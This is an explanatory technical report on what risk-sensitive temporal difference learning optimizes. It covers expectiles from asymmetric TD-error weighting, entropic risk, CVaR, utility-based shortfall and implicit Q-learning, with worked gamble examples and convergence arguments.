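# What objective does risk-sensitive temporal difference learning optimize?

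## What does ordinary temporal difference learning optimize, and where can risk enter?

Temporal difference (TD) learning is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. The agent estimates how much reward lies ahead of each situation. After every step, it adds the reward it just received to its estimate for the new situation. This sum is a slightly better-informed estimate for the previous situation, so the agent moves its old estimate a little towards it. Richard Sutton formalized the method in 1988. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the same idea to choosing actions.

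Ordinary TD learning ignores risk, so it gives a coin toss for 9 or nothing the same value as a sure 4.5. This is often fine, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority, where a gentler treatment that does slightly less for the majority may be preferable. Risk-sensitive versions of TD learning change the update so that the agent avoids or seeks uncertain outcomes. Understanding how this changes the goal of learning requires knowing what the ordinary update achieves and why.

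### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities don't also depend on earlier history. A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability distribution over actions.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite. Rewards matter over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or about ten when γ is 0.9. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues,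 2026) notes that some policy always achieves the highest expected return from every state at once.

This report uses a small example throughout. In the start state, the agent can play safe or gamble. Playing safe gives an immediate reward of 4 and ends the episode. Gambling gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 10, or a bad state, which gives 0. The episode then ends. With γ = 0.9, the return from gambling is 9 or 0, so its expected value is 4.5, and an agent that maximizes expected return gambles.

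### How the estimate moves, and where it stops

Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. The target is r + γV(s′). The TD error is the target minus the current estimate, and the agent adds a fraction η of it, the step size, to that estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + η (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Suppose the agent always gambles, has already learned that the good state is worth 10 and the bad state 0, and currently values the start at 3. If the coin lands well, the target is 9 and the TD error is +6, so with η = 0.1 the estimate rises to 3.6. If it lands badly, the target is 0 and the error is −3, so the estimate falls to 2.7. The average error is +1.5, so over many tries the estimate rises until it reaches 4.5, where the two possible errors, +4.5 and −4.5, cancel on average.

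A fixed point is a set of estimates that the expected update leaves unchanged. For the TD rule, this requires the average TD error to be zero in every state, which rearranges to

V(s) = E(r + γV(s′))

where E stands for the expected value. This is the Bellman equation, and its only solution is the expected return. The gap between the right side and the left is the Bellman error. A lemma in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) equates it with the expected TD error.

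When the estimate is 4.5, the errors average to zero, but each is still 4.5 in size. Further learning won't shrink them, because they come from the coin flip rather than from a lack of knowledge. Risk can enter through a function that treats errors of +4.5 and −4.5 unequally. The function's outputs will generally not average to zero at 4.5, so the estimate has to settle at a different value.

Q-learning follows the same pattern, except that its target assumes the best available action in the next state:

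Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

At its fixed point, the learned values equal the expected returns under optimal play. In the example, the agent learns a value of 4 for playing safe and 4.5 for gambling, so it chooses to gamble.

### Why sampled updates get there

Let T be the operation that replaces every Q-value by its expected target. Apply T to two different tables of Q-values, Q₁ and Q₂, and compare the results. The rewards are the same in both and cancel. What remains is γ times an average of differences between next-state maxima, and neither averaging nor taking a maximum can make the largest difference larger. So

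max |TQ₁ − TQ₂| ≤ γ max |Q₁ − Q₂|

An operation that shrinks distances by a constant factor in this way is called a contraction. It can have only one fixed point, because applying it to two fixed points would have to shrink the distance between them while leaving both unchanged. Repeating the operation from any starting table converges geometrically to that fixed point. With γ = 0.9, for example, 22 rounds reduce the error to less than a tenth of its initial value.

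A learning agent cannot apply T because it does not know the probabilities. It sees only one next state at a time. Stochastic approximation, introduced by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951, finds the fixed point of an operation from noisy samples by moving part of the way towards each one. The samples must be right on average. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) gives the usual conditions on the step sizes, which are that for each state and action they must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The first condition ensures that the estimate can move as far as it needs to from a bad start, and the second limits the accumulated noise. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit satisfies both if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

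Q-learning can be biased before it converges. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the largest true value, so Q-learning tends to overestimate values while data are scarce. Chen and colleagues prove that plain Q-learning can need about 1/(1−γ) times as many samples as the best possible method, and they connect this inefficiency with the overestimation. The resulting behaviour may look risk-seeking, but it fades as data accumulate. The effect of a risk-sensitive update persists because the update changes the fixed point that the agent approaches with more data.

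### Means build on means

Ordinary temporal difference learning relies on a property of averages. The expected return from a state equals the expected reward plus γ times the average of the expected returns from the next states. The agent therefore needs to know only the mean return from each next state, however complicated the future beyond it is.

Variance lacks this property. In the example, the return is always 10 from the good state and always 0 from the bad state, so both have zero variance, but the return from gambling has a variance of 20.25. That figure can't be computed from the two zeros without also using the means of the next states. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a Bellman-type equation for variance exists but is not monotone, so raising the numbers for the next states can lower the result. This rules out using TD learning directly.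 An agent can instead learn the mean of the return and the mean of its square, whose updates together form a contraction, and compute the variance from the two. This is enough to evaluate a given policy, but finding the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, even when all the probabilities are known.

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the term "Bellman closed" for a set of statistics whose values at a state can be computed from the reward and the values of the same statistics at the next states, whatever the decision process. With discounting, if each statistic is the mean of some function of the return, the only finite sets that qualify are those that carry the same information as the first few moments (the mean, the mean square and so on). In *Beyond Average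 Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) consider problems without discounting and with a fixed number of steps, where exponential functions of the return also qualify. They note that quantiles are not known to belong to any Bellman closed set.

### Three ways to price a gamble

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent values as much as a gamble. The classical method takes the mean of the outcomes' utilities under a function u and converts it back into an amount: u⁻¹(E u(X)). With square-root utility, the gamble between 9 and 0 has a mean utility of 1.5, so its certainty equivalent is 2.25, half its mean. The agent is risk-averse because the square root flattens as amounts grow.

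Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility:

−(1/θ) log E exp(−θX)

A positive θ is risk-averse and a negative θ is risk-seeking. For the same gamble, θ = 0.1 gives 3.52, θ = 1 gives 0.69 and θ = −0.1 gives 5.48. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) notes that for small θ the formula is approximately the mean minus θ/2 times the variance. At θ = 0.1 this approximation gives 3.49, close to the exact 3.52. At θ = 1 it gives about −5.6, which is below the gamble's worst outcome, so reading entropic risk as "mean minus variance" is reliable only when θ is small.

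Entropic risk is also convenient over many steps, because adding a sure 100 to both outcomes raises it by exactly 100. The square-root agent, by contrast, values the enlarged gamble at 104.45, almost its mean of 104.5. Its aversion to the same coin toss therefore depends on what it already has, which in a sequential problem is the reward earned so far.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.5, the gamble's CVaR is 0 because the worse half of outcomes is all zeros. At α = 0.6, the worst fraction also includes wins with a total probability of 0.1, so the average is 0.1 × 9 / 0.6 = 1.5. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean. An agent that values the gamble by CVaR at α = 0.6, or by entropic risk at θ = 0.1, chooses the safe 4.

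These formulas cannot be used directly in a TD update, because the agent sees only one outcome at a time. The entropic formula applied to a single outcome x returns x, because the logarithm undoes the exponential. Averaging many such results gives the ordinary mean, so the risk aversion is lost.

### Where the nonlinearity can go

In a problem with several steps, whole-return risk applies the risk measure once, to the distribution of the return, while nested risk applies it at every step, to the reward plus the next step's risk-adjusted value. Rigter gives an example with four equally likely two-step runs, the worst two of which end in losses of 4 and 2. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the whole return is −3, the average of those two returns. The nested CVaR is −4, because keeping only the worse transition at both steps leaves only the run that loses 4.

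A designer of learning rules must choose which part of the update to make nonlinear. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) studies nonlinear functions of the reward and of the target, while Shen and colleagues apply one to the TD error.

| What the function bends | What the update adds to V(s), before the step size |
|---|---|
| Reward | g(r) + γV(s′) − V(s) |
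| Target | h(r + γV(s′)) − V(s) |
| TD error | u(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) |

Applying a nonlinear function g to the reward is the mildest change. If g is bounded, the standard convergence results still hold, and the policy maximizes the expected discounted sum of the transformed rewards. This objective is well defined but may not be the intended one. For example, if g is the square root and there is no discounting, ten certain rewards of 1 count for 10 in total, while one certain reward of 10 counts for 3.16, even though neither case involves uncertainty. Because the objective adds up steps one by one, it is also unaffected by whether good steps tend to come together or to offset bad ones, even though the total varies far more when they come together.

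A transform can be applied to the whole target, where it affects everything that lies ahead, or to the estimated value inside the target. van Hasselt and colleagues show that the update remains a contraction if the product of the functions' steepest slopes is less than one. They also show that such a function can produce risk aversion as a side effect. For a positive next value v, they replace γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1. Compare a sure next value of 1 with a one-in-a-hundred chance of 200. Ordinary discounting always gives the long shot a higher value, because its mean is 2. With γ = 0.5, the new rule gives the sure option a value of 0.41 and the long shot 0.13.

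Applying a transform u with u(0) = 0 to the TD error doesn't change the estimate of a sure outcome, because a correct estimate produces no error. The estimate of an uncertain outcome settles where u(TD error) averages to zero. For instance, doubling every negative error moves the estimate for the gamble from 4.5 to 3, an asymmetrically weighted mean called an expectile. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) acknowledges that an earlier rule of this type yields risk-sensitive policies, but finds no formal correspondence between them and free energies, the family of log-of-mean-exponential formulas that includes entropic risk.

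Contraction can guarantee that a modified TD update converges to a unique set of values, but we still need to know what those values represent. In ordinary TD learning, they represent expected return, which is defined independently of the update. If a designer changes the update, does the resulting policy still maximize some quantity that could have been defined in advance?

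## What is learned when bad surprises are weighted more than good ones?

For one simple error transform, the answer to that question is yes. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, multiply every positive TD error by 1 − κ and every negative one by 1 + κ, where κ (kappa) is a number between −1 and 1 that the designer picks. If δ stands for the TD error, the update is

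V(s) ← V(s) + η (1 − κ) δ, when δ is positive

V(s) ← V(s) + η (1 + κ) δ, when δ is negative

Setting κ = 0 gives ordinary TD learning. At κ = 0.5, a bad surprise moves the estimate three times as far as an equally large good one, and at κ = −0.5 the reverse is true. The Q-learning version applies the same two factors to the Q-learning error.

### Why change the errors and not the returns?

The more obvious approach is to choose a utility function and maximize the expected utility of the return. Neuneier and Mihatsch saw several obstacles to this. If the function penalizes variance, the best action depends on the rewards already received, so the agent can't choose it from the current state alone. Exponential utility removes that dependence, but with discounting the best policy still changes over time, because discounting shrinks the later stakes and an agent with exponential utility is less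 averse to small gambles. They also saw no way to learn such a policy from experience without a model of the environment. A designer could instead add past rewards to the state, which enlarges the problem, or exaggerate large losses in the reward function, which requires prior knowledge of the task.

Multiplying the errors leaves the states and rewards unchanged, but the designer has to choose a learning rule first and then work out what it optimizes. Neuneier and Mihatsch proved that their rule has exactly one solution and described that solution near κ = 0 and κ = 1, but they left the connection with utility theory to future work. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the rule a heuristic. That description is fair if the goal is exponential utility, but the solution has an exact interpretation from statistics for every κ between 0 and 1.

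### Where the estimate settles

Let X be the random target and v the estimate. The estimate stops moving on average when the weighted upward pushes balance the weighted downward ones:

(1 − κ) E[(X − v)⁺] = (1 + κ) E[(v − X)⁺]

Here (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. For a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, with κ = 0.5, the equation is 0.5 × ½ × (10 − v) = 1.5 × ½ × v, so v = 2.5. A risk-neutral agent would give the gamble the same value if it assumed the chance of winning was 1/4.

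In the running example, discounting reduces the 10 to 9, so the gamble's value is 2.25 and the agent prefers the safe 4. Mild risk aversion is enough to produce this preference, since the agent switches to the safe action as soon as κ exceeds 1/9.

The solution v is an expectile, a statistic that Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced in 1987. Bellini, Klar and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized quantiles as risk measures*, define the expectile at level τ by the equation

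τ E[(X − v)⁺] = (1 − τ) E[(v − X)⁺]

and note that it has exactly one solution whenever X has a finite mean. Dividing the balance condition for the κ rule by 2 puts it in this form, with τ = (1 − κ)/2. So κ = 0.5 gives the expectile at level 0.25, and κ = 0 gives the expectile at level 0.5, which is the mean.

Rearranging the balance condition gives a formula that is easier to interpret:

v = E[X] − κ E|X − v|

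The learned value equals the mean outcome minus κ times the average size of the surprises that remain after learning. For the gamble between 0 and 10, the remaining surprises are +7.5 and −2.5. Their average size is 5, so the learned value is again 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The agent still learns the exact value of a sure outcome, but it approaches that value more slowly from below than from above. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, each update closes 5% of the gap when the estimate is too low and 15% when it is too high, so an agent that starts with low estimates looks overcautious for a while even in a deterministic environment.

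For any gamble with two outcomes, the rule multiplies the odds of the better one by (1 − κ)/(1 + κ), which is 1/3 at κ = 0.5. A 99% chance of winning then counts as 97.1%, and a 1% chance as 0.34%. Shen and colleagues call the distorted figure a subjective probability and point out that a risk-averse transform always understates the chance of the better outcome.

With more than two outcomes, whether an outcome is a good or bad surprise depends on the rest of the gamble. Suppose 0, 4 and 10 are equally likely. An ordinary TD learner values the gamble at its mean, 4.67, so 4 is a slightly bad surprise. At κ = 0.5 the value is only 2.8, so 4 is a good surprise. The switch happens at κ = 0.2, where the value is exactly 4. Because an outcome's weight depends on the other outcomes, no fixed utility function of the outcome reproduces the rule. The rule does match the linear-utility case of economist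 Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes below the gamble's certainty equivalent.

### From one gamble to many steps

In a sequential problem the target includes the estimated value of the next state, which is itself the result of the same kind of balancing. The Q-values therefore settle where

Q(s, a) = expectile of r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

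with the expectile taken over the possible next states, and over the reward if that is random too.

Neuneier and Mihatsch show that this equation has exactly one solution when κ lies strictly between −1 and 1. The argument resembles the one for ordinary Q-learning. The error transform is a line with a bend at zero, and its slope is always either 1 − κ or 1 + κ. Changing a TD error by some amount therefore changes the update by at least 1 − |κ| times that amount. One round of expected updates with step size η then shrinks the distance between any two tables of Q-values by at least the factor

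1 − η (1 − |κ|)(1 − γ)

The paper states this bound for every step size below 1, but a large step can overshoot. The bound holds when η is at most 1/(1 + |κ|). This is enough to prove that a unique solution exists, because the solution doesn't depend on η. The sampled rule converges to this solution with probability one if the values are stored in a table, the step sizes meet the usual conditions, and every state and action is visited repeatedly.

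Convergence slows as κ approaches either end of its range. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, each round multiplies the error by at most 0.95 at κ = 0 and at most 0.975 at κ = 0.5. Cutting the initial error to a tenth therefore takes up to 45 rounds at κ = 0 and up to 91 at κ = 0.5.

The greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state, also maximizes a definite quantity, because expectiles are monotone. Bellini and colleagues show that raising any outcome with positive probability raises the expectile. A better continuation from the next state is therefore always better for the present state too, which is not true of variance, as the previous section explained. The greedy policy thus achieves the highest possible value from every state. Shen and colleagues write the corresponding objective as a chain of valuations, each applied to the reward plus the discounted valuation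 of the next step. With the κ rule, each valuation is an expectile, so the agent maximizes a nested expectile that depends only on the decision process and κ, not on how learning proceeds. This nested expectile generally differs from the expectile of the whole return, because the agent adjusts for risk at every step.

### What kind of risk aversion is this?

Bellini and colleagues ask which statistics are sensible measures of risk, among all those that minimize an average loss with one convex penalty for overshooting and another for undershooting. This family includes quantiles, which minimize a weighted absolute error, and expectiles, which minimize a weighted squared error. Of these statistics, only expectiles on the risk-averse side (κ ≥ 0 in the present notation) satisfy coherence, a standard that financial mathematicians use for risk measures.

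Coherence requires more than monotonicity. Adding a sure amount to a gamble must raise its value by that amount, and multiplying the stakes must multiply the value by the same factor. At κ = 0.5, a fair gamble between 0 and 100 is worth 25, and one between 0 and 10 is worth 2.5. Entropic risk doesn't scale this way. With θ = 0.1, it values the same gambles at 6.93 and 3.80, respectively. An agent that uses expectiles therefore behaves the same whether its rewards are in dollars or cents. It also gives up the same share of expected value to avoid risk whether the stakes are trivial or ruinous, which not every designer will want.

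The remaining requirement is that two gambles held together are worth at least the sum of their separate values. At κ = 0.5, two independent gambles that each pay 0 or 10 with equal probability are worth 2.5 each but 6.67 together, because one often pays 10 when the other pays 0.

CVaR is also coherent, but it ignores improvements outside the worst outcomes. At α = 0.5, it assigns 0 to a fair gamble between 0 and 10 and to one between 0 and 20, while the expectile at κ = 0.5 rises from 2.5 for the first gamble to 5 for the second.

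CVaR is also harder to learn from single samples. A statistic is "elicitable" if it is the unique minimizer of the average of some loss over individual outcomes, so an agent can learn it by taking a small step down the slope of that loss after each sample. For the expectile, this procedure is the κ rule applied to a fixed stream of outcomes. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, proves that the mean is the only elicitable spectral risk measure. Spectral risk measures are the coherent measures that average outcomes with more weight on worse ranks. CVaR is one of them, so it is not elicitable. Expectiles fall outside this class and are both coherent and elicitable.

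### The same value as a worst case

Bellini and colleagues also prove that the expectile is the lowest mean an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a weight, subject to two limits. The weights must average 1 under the true probabilities, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1, and the largest weight may be at most (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) times the smallest.

At κ = 0.5, the adversary can weight one outcome at most 3 times as heavily as another. For the fair gamble between 0 and 10, its best choice is a weight of 1.5 on the loss and 0.5 on the win. This changes their probabilities to 3/4 and 1/4, which gives a mean of 2.5. In general, the adversary puts the heavier weight on outcomes at or below the expectile and the lighter weight on those above it.

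Applying this at each step, the κ rule can also be described as maximizing ordinary expected return in an environment where an adversary distorts the transition probabilities after every action, within the same limit each time. A designer who doubts the transition probabilities could choose κ on that basis. This matches real uncertainty only roughly, because the adversary can't make an impossible event possible, and real mistakes about an environment often concern events that nobody thought could happen.

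The limit on the weights also restricts how heavily the agent can weight rare disasters. A 1% chance of losing 100, with nothing gained or lost otherwise, has a mean of −1. At κ = 0.5 the expectile is −2.94, because the agent can never treat an event as more than three times as likely as it is. Entropic risk has no such limit and gives −54 at θ = 0.1. Which is preferable depends on whether losing 100 is ordinary or irreversible, a difference that κ does not represent.

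The ceiling has the advantage of limiting how much errors in the modelled outcomes can change the value. Bellini and colleagues show that if one distribution of outcomes can be turned into another by moving outcomes an average distance d, their expectiles differ by at most (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) times d. At κ = 0.5, errors that average 1 unit in the modelled outcomes of a single step can shift that step's value by at most 3 units. The guarantee weakens rapidly as κ approaches 1.

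### The extremes of κ

As κ approaches 1, the upward pushes vanish and the value falls towards the worst outcome that has positive probability. How close κ must be to 1 depends on how likely that outcome is. These are the values of two gambles between 0 and 10:

| κ | Value of a 50% chance of 10 | Value of a 99% chance of 10 | Limit on the ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.5 | 9.97 | 3 (in the agent's favour) |
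| 0 | 5 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.71 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.39 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.32 | 199 |

Setting κ = 0.9 almost eliminates the value of the fair gamble but barely affects the gamble with a 1% chance of failure. A theorem by Neuneier and Mihatsch shows the same dependence on the probability of bad outcomes in the general case. As κ approaches 1, the worst-case return of the learned policy approaches the best achievable worst case, but the bound on the remaining gap is looser when the worst transitions are rare. As κ approaches 0, the policy's expected return approaches the optimum. The bound on the loss in expected return is proportional to κ and to the difference between the best expected return and the best worst-case return, which Neuneier and Mihatsch take as a measure of the problem's risk.

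An algorithm for the worst case already existed. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Q̂-learning, which finds policies that minimize the worst-case total discounted cost. Lecture slides by Tosatto (2018), *Risk Aware RL*, write the update for rewards as

Q(s, a) ← min( Q(s, a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) )

The agent keeps the lowest target it has seen instead of averaging targets. Its objective is the worst possible return. In this case, applying the criterion to the whole return or step by step gives the same result, because the worst run consists of the worst transition at every step.

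The estimates in Q̂-learning can only go down, so they must start high. An agent that begins by valuing the gamble between 0 and 10 at −5 will never correct the mistake. Likewise, a single faulty reading of a very low reward permanently lowers a Q̂-learner's estimate. A κ-learner recovers from such a reading if κ is below 1. If κ is exactly 1, the κ rule has the same defect as Q̂-learning, because any estimate at or below the worst outcome satisfies the balance condition and the solution is no longer unique.

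Neuneier and Mihatsch object that the worst-case criterion gives full weight to events that in practice never happen. In their artificial stock market the price can always fall, so a worst-case investor never buys. They meant their parameter to allow objectives between the worst case and the ordinary expected return.

As κ approaches −1, the updates that lower the value shrink to zero, and the value rises towards the best possible outcome, however unlikely. Such an agent would value a one-in-a-million chance of 10 at almost 10. This limit has a practical use in which the agent is not meant to seek risk.

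### Whose randomness counts as risk?

A TD error can be negative because the environment produced a bad outcome or because the agent picked a worse action than usual. A learner that keeps only state values cannot distinguish these two causes.

In one deterministic example, a state has two actions, one that always gives a reward of 10 and one that always gives 0. If the policy chooses between them with equal probability, a state-value learner's targets are 10 and 0 equally often, and at κ = 0.5 it learns a value of 2.5 for the state. An action-value learner's target is the same every time it takes a given action, so it learns values of exactly 10 and 0, which average to 5 under the policy. If an earlier decision is between a sure reward of 4 and entering this state, with no discounting, the state-value learner takes the 4 and the action-value learner enters the state.

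Shen and colleagues build the second treatment into their definition by applying the risk-sensitive valuation to each action separately and then taking an ordinary average over the actions the policy might choose. Q-learning also doesn't count the randomness of the next action as risk, because its target uses the best next action rather than a randomly chosen one. An action-value learner does count that randomness as risk if its target uses the next action the agent actually takes, as in SARSA.

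The effect matters whenever an agent explores. Suppose the policy picks the better of the two actions 95% of the time. Its average reward is 9.5, but a state-value learner with κ = 0.5 settles at 8.64. The difference of 0.86 comes from the agent's own exploration and would disappear if exploration stopped. Until then, the agent may avoid a safe state only because it tends to explore there.

### Lucky transitions and good actions

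The same confusion arises with the sign reversed in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Q-learning tends to overestimate more here because the maximum in its target includes actions that never occur in the data, and the agent can't try them to correct its estimates.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the maximum with an upper expectile over the actions in the data. The paper proves that a bounded variable's expectile approaches the variable's largest possible value as the level τ approaches 1, so a high τ approximates the value of the best action in the dataset without evaluating actions outside it.

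The direct way to do this would be to apply the asymmetric weights to the whole TD error. Kostrikov and colleagues reject it because a high target may come from a "lucky" transition rather than a good action. If the safe action in the running example paid 5 instead of 4, it would be better than the gamble, which has an expected payoff of 4.5. But at τ = 0.7 (κ = −0.4), the asymmetric rule would learn a value of 5 for playing safe and 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 for gambling. It would then pick the gamble, although the aim was to find the action with the higher expected return.

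Implicit Q-learning splits the update in two. It fits the Q-values to r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over good and bad luck. It then fits the state value V(s) to an upper expectile of Q(s, a) over the actions in the dataset. In the modified example, the Q-values are 5 and 4.5. If the data contain both actions equally often, the state value is 4.85, close to the better action's value of 5. A separate step trains the policy to imitate the actions in the data, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds the state value.

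A risk-averse agent needs the opposite arrangement, with a lower expectile over the environment's randomness and an ordinary average or a maximum over its own actions. In both cases the designer has to decide which source of randomness to weight asymmetrically. A single asymmetric weight on the TD error of a state value applies to randomness from both the environment and the agent's actions.

Implicit Q-learning remains in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it as a way to improve on the data without maximizing over unsupported actions, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical level. The latter calls the resulting values conservative, which they are compared with a maximum over all actions, but they are optimistic compared with the average action in the data.

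At a level of 0.7, the state value also depends on how often each action appears in the data. If only 5% of the data in the modified example came from playing safe, the state value would be 4.55 instead of 4.85, even though the better action would still be worth 5. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the method recovers the best value available in the data only in the limit as τ approaches 1.

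## Which other transforms of the error have a well-defined answer?

The κ rule multiplies all good surprises by one constant and all bad surprises by another, whatever their size. A designer might prefer a curve, for instance one that leaves small surprises almost unchanged and exaggerates large losses. Shen and colleagues worked out what an agent learns when the update passes the TD error through a general increasing function u. The estimate m for a random target X settles where

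E u(X − m) = x₀

Here x₀ is a constant that the update subtracts from every transformed error. The natural choice is x₀ = u(0), because a correct prediction then leaves the estimate unchanged.

Financial mathematicians call the solution m a utility-based shortfall. It is the highest price someone can pay for the gamble X while the expected utility of what remains, X − m, still reaches x₀. Adding a sure 100 to the gamble therefore raises m by exactly 100, whatever the shape of u. The square-root utility discussed earlier lacked this property because it applied to the outcomes themselves and not to their difference from m.

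If u is continuous and strictly increasing, the equation has only one solution, because subtracting a larger value from every outcome lowers the average utility of what remains. Improving an outcome never lowers the solution. These properties are enough for the expectile result to hold here too, so the greedy policy maximizes the nested shortfall.

Any other choice of x₀ changes the objective even without randomness. Let y₀ be the error at which u equals x₀. If the target is always 4, the learned value is 4 − y₀, as if y₀ were subtracted from every reward. In an endless task without randomness, this lowers all values by y₀/(1−γ) and changes no decisions. But if the agent can end the episode early, a positive y₀ gives it a reason to do so that is unrelated to risk. In what follows, x₀ and u(0) are both zero.

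### What exponential and power transforms learn

Take the exponential transform u(δ) = (1 − exp(−θδ))/θ. Setting its average to zero gives

E exp(−θX) = exp(−θm)

and solving for m gives −(1/θ) log E exp(−θX), which is entropic risk. The update itself contains no logarithm, so it can average single outcomes without losing the risk aversion. With θ = 0.1, the running gamble between 9 and 0 settles at the correct 3.52. A win there produces an error of 5.48, which the transform reduces to 4.22, and a loss produces an error of −3.52, which it enlarges to −4.22.

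Several later papers reach the same update from a loss function. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) starts from a strictly convex loss whose only minimum is at the entropic value. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) derives the update from a measure of mismatch common in audio processing. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies how to learn the nested entropic value from a fixed dataset.

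The same transform is risk-seeking when θ is negative. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) describes an offline method, Extreme Q-learning, that applies this risk-seeking form to the spread of Q-values across the actions in a dataset. The transform plays the same role in that method as the upper expectile does in implicit Q-learning.

If u is a power function, whether the agent is risk-averse or risk-seeking depends on how likely the better outcome is. Suppose u turns a good surprise δ into δ^p and a bad surprise −δ into −δ^p. For a gamble with two outcomes, the balance condition then raises the odds of the better outcome to the power 1/p. With p = 2, a 10% chance counts as 25% and a 90% chance as 75%. With p = 1/2, they count as 1.2% and 98.8%.

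Shen and colleagues wanted this flexibility to model people. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people overweight small probabilities of a gain and underweight large ones, and a separate function represents this distortion. A transform that is convex for good surprises and concave for bad ones produces a similar distortion without a separate function, and an agent can learn with it from experience.

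### How much the slope may vary

Shen and colleagues prove that, under the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration, sampled Q-learning converges to the unique value with probability one if the slope of u stays between two positive numbers ε and L. This means that for any two different errors x and y, the ratio of u(x) − u(y) to x − y lies between ε and L.

To see why this works, compare two tables of Q-values whose largest difference is D. For one state and action, let d be the difference between the two entries. For each possible next state, let d′ be the difference between the two tables' best values there. Neither d nor d′ exceeds D in size. The rewards cancel, as they did for ordinary Q-learning, so the two TD errors differ by γd′ − d. The transformed errors differ by ξ(γd′ − d), where ξ is some number between ε and L that may vary with the next state. After one expected update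 with step size η, the two entries differ by

(1 − η E(ξ)) d + ηγ E(ξd′)

If η is at most 1/L, the factor in front of d cannot be negative. The whole expression is then at most (1 − η(1−γ) E(ξ)) D in size. Since E(ξ) is at least ε, one round of updates multiplies the largest difference between the tables by at most

1 − ηε(1 − γ)

This is less than 1, so the expected update is a contraction. The lower limit ε makes the agent correct every error at some minimum rate. The upper limit L prevents overshooting and keeps the effect of one noisy sample in proportion to its size.

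The largest step size this argument permits is 1/L, which makes the factor 1 − (ε/L)(1−γ). Only the ratio of the two slopes matters, because doubling u and halving the step size leaves the updates unchanged. For the κ rule with κ = 0.9, the slopes are 0.1 and 1.9, so L is 19 times ε. With γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the error by at most 0.9995, compared with 0.99 for a risk-neutral agent. Cutting the initial error to a tenth can take about 4,400 rounds instead of 230.

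Learning can actually be this slow even in an environment with no risk, such as a single state that always gives the same reward and leads back to itself. If the estimate starts too low, every TD error is positive and the risk-averse κ rule scales it by the small slope of 0.1, so the estimate's error is multiplied by exactly 0.9995 each round.

The slowness comes from the size of the steps, not from the objective. If the agent knew the transition probabilities, it could replace each estimate with the exact shortfall of its target. Raising all next-state values by some amount raises the target by γ times that amount, and the shortfall can't rise by more than the target does. An exact round therefore shrinks errors by the factor γ for every increasing u, and the agent with κ = 0.9 needs the same 230 rounds as a risk-neutral one. This argument doesn't require the slope conditions, which only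 affect how a learner reaches the optimal values. With bounded rewards, the nested objective therefore has exactly one set of optimal values for any continuous, strictly increasing u.

### Curves that are too steep or too flat

The slope conditions exclude exponential and power functions. The slope of the exponential transform is exp(−θδ), which grows without limit for bad surprises and falls towards zero for good ones. A power function with exponent p below 1 is infinitely steep at zero and almost flat far from it. If p is above 1, the function is flat at zero and grows steeper without limit further out.

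Shen and colleagues fix the exponential case by truncating the transform. If the absolute value of every reward is at most R, that of every optimal value is at most R/(1−γ), and that of every TD error at the solution is at most 2R/(1−γ). The truncated transform follows the exponential curve within that error range and continues outside it as straight lines of positive slope. Since no error at the solution reaches the lines, the truncated transform has the same fixed point as the original. It also satisfies both slope conditions, so the convergence theorem applies.

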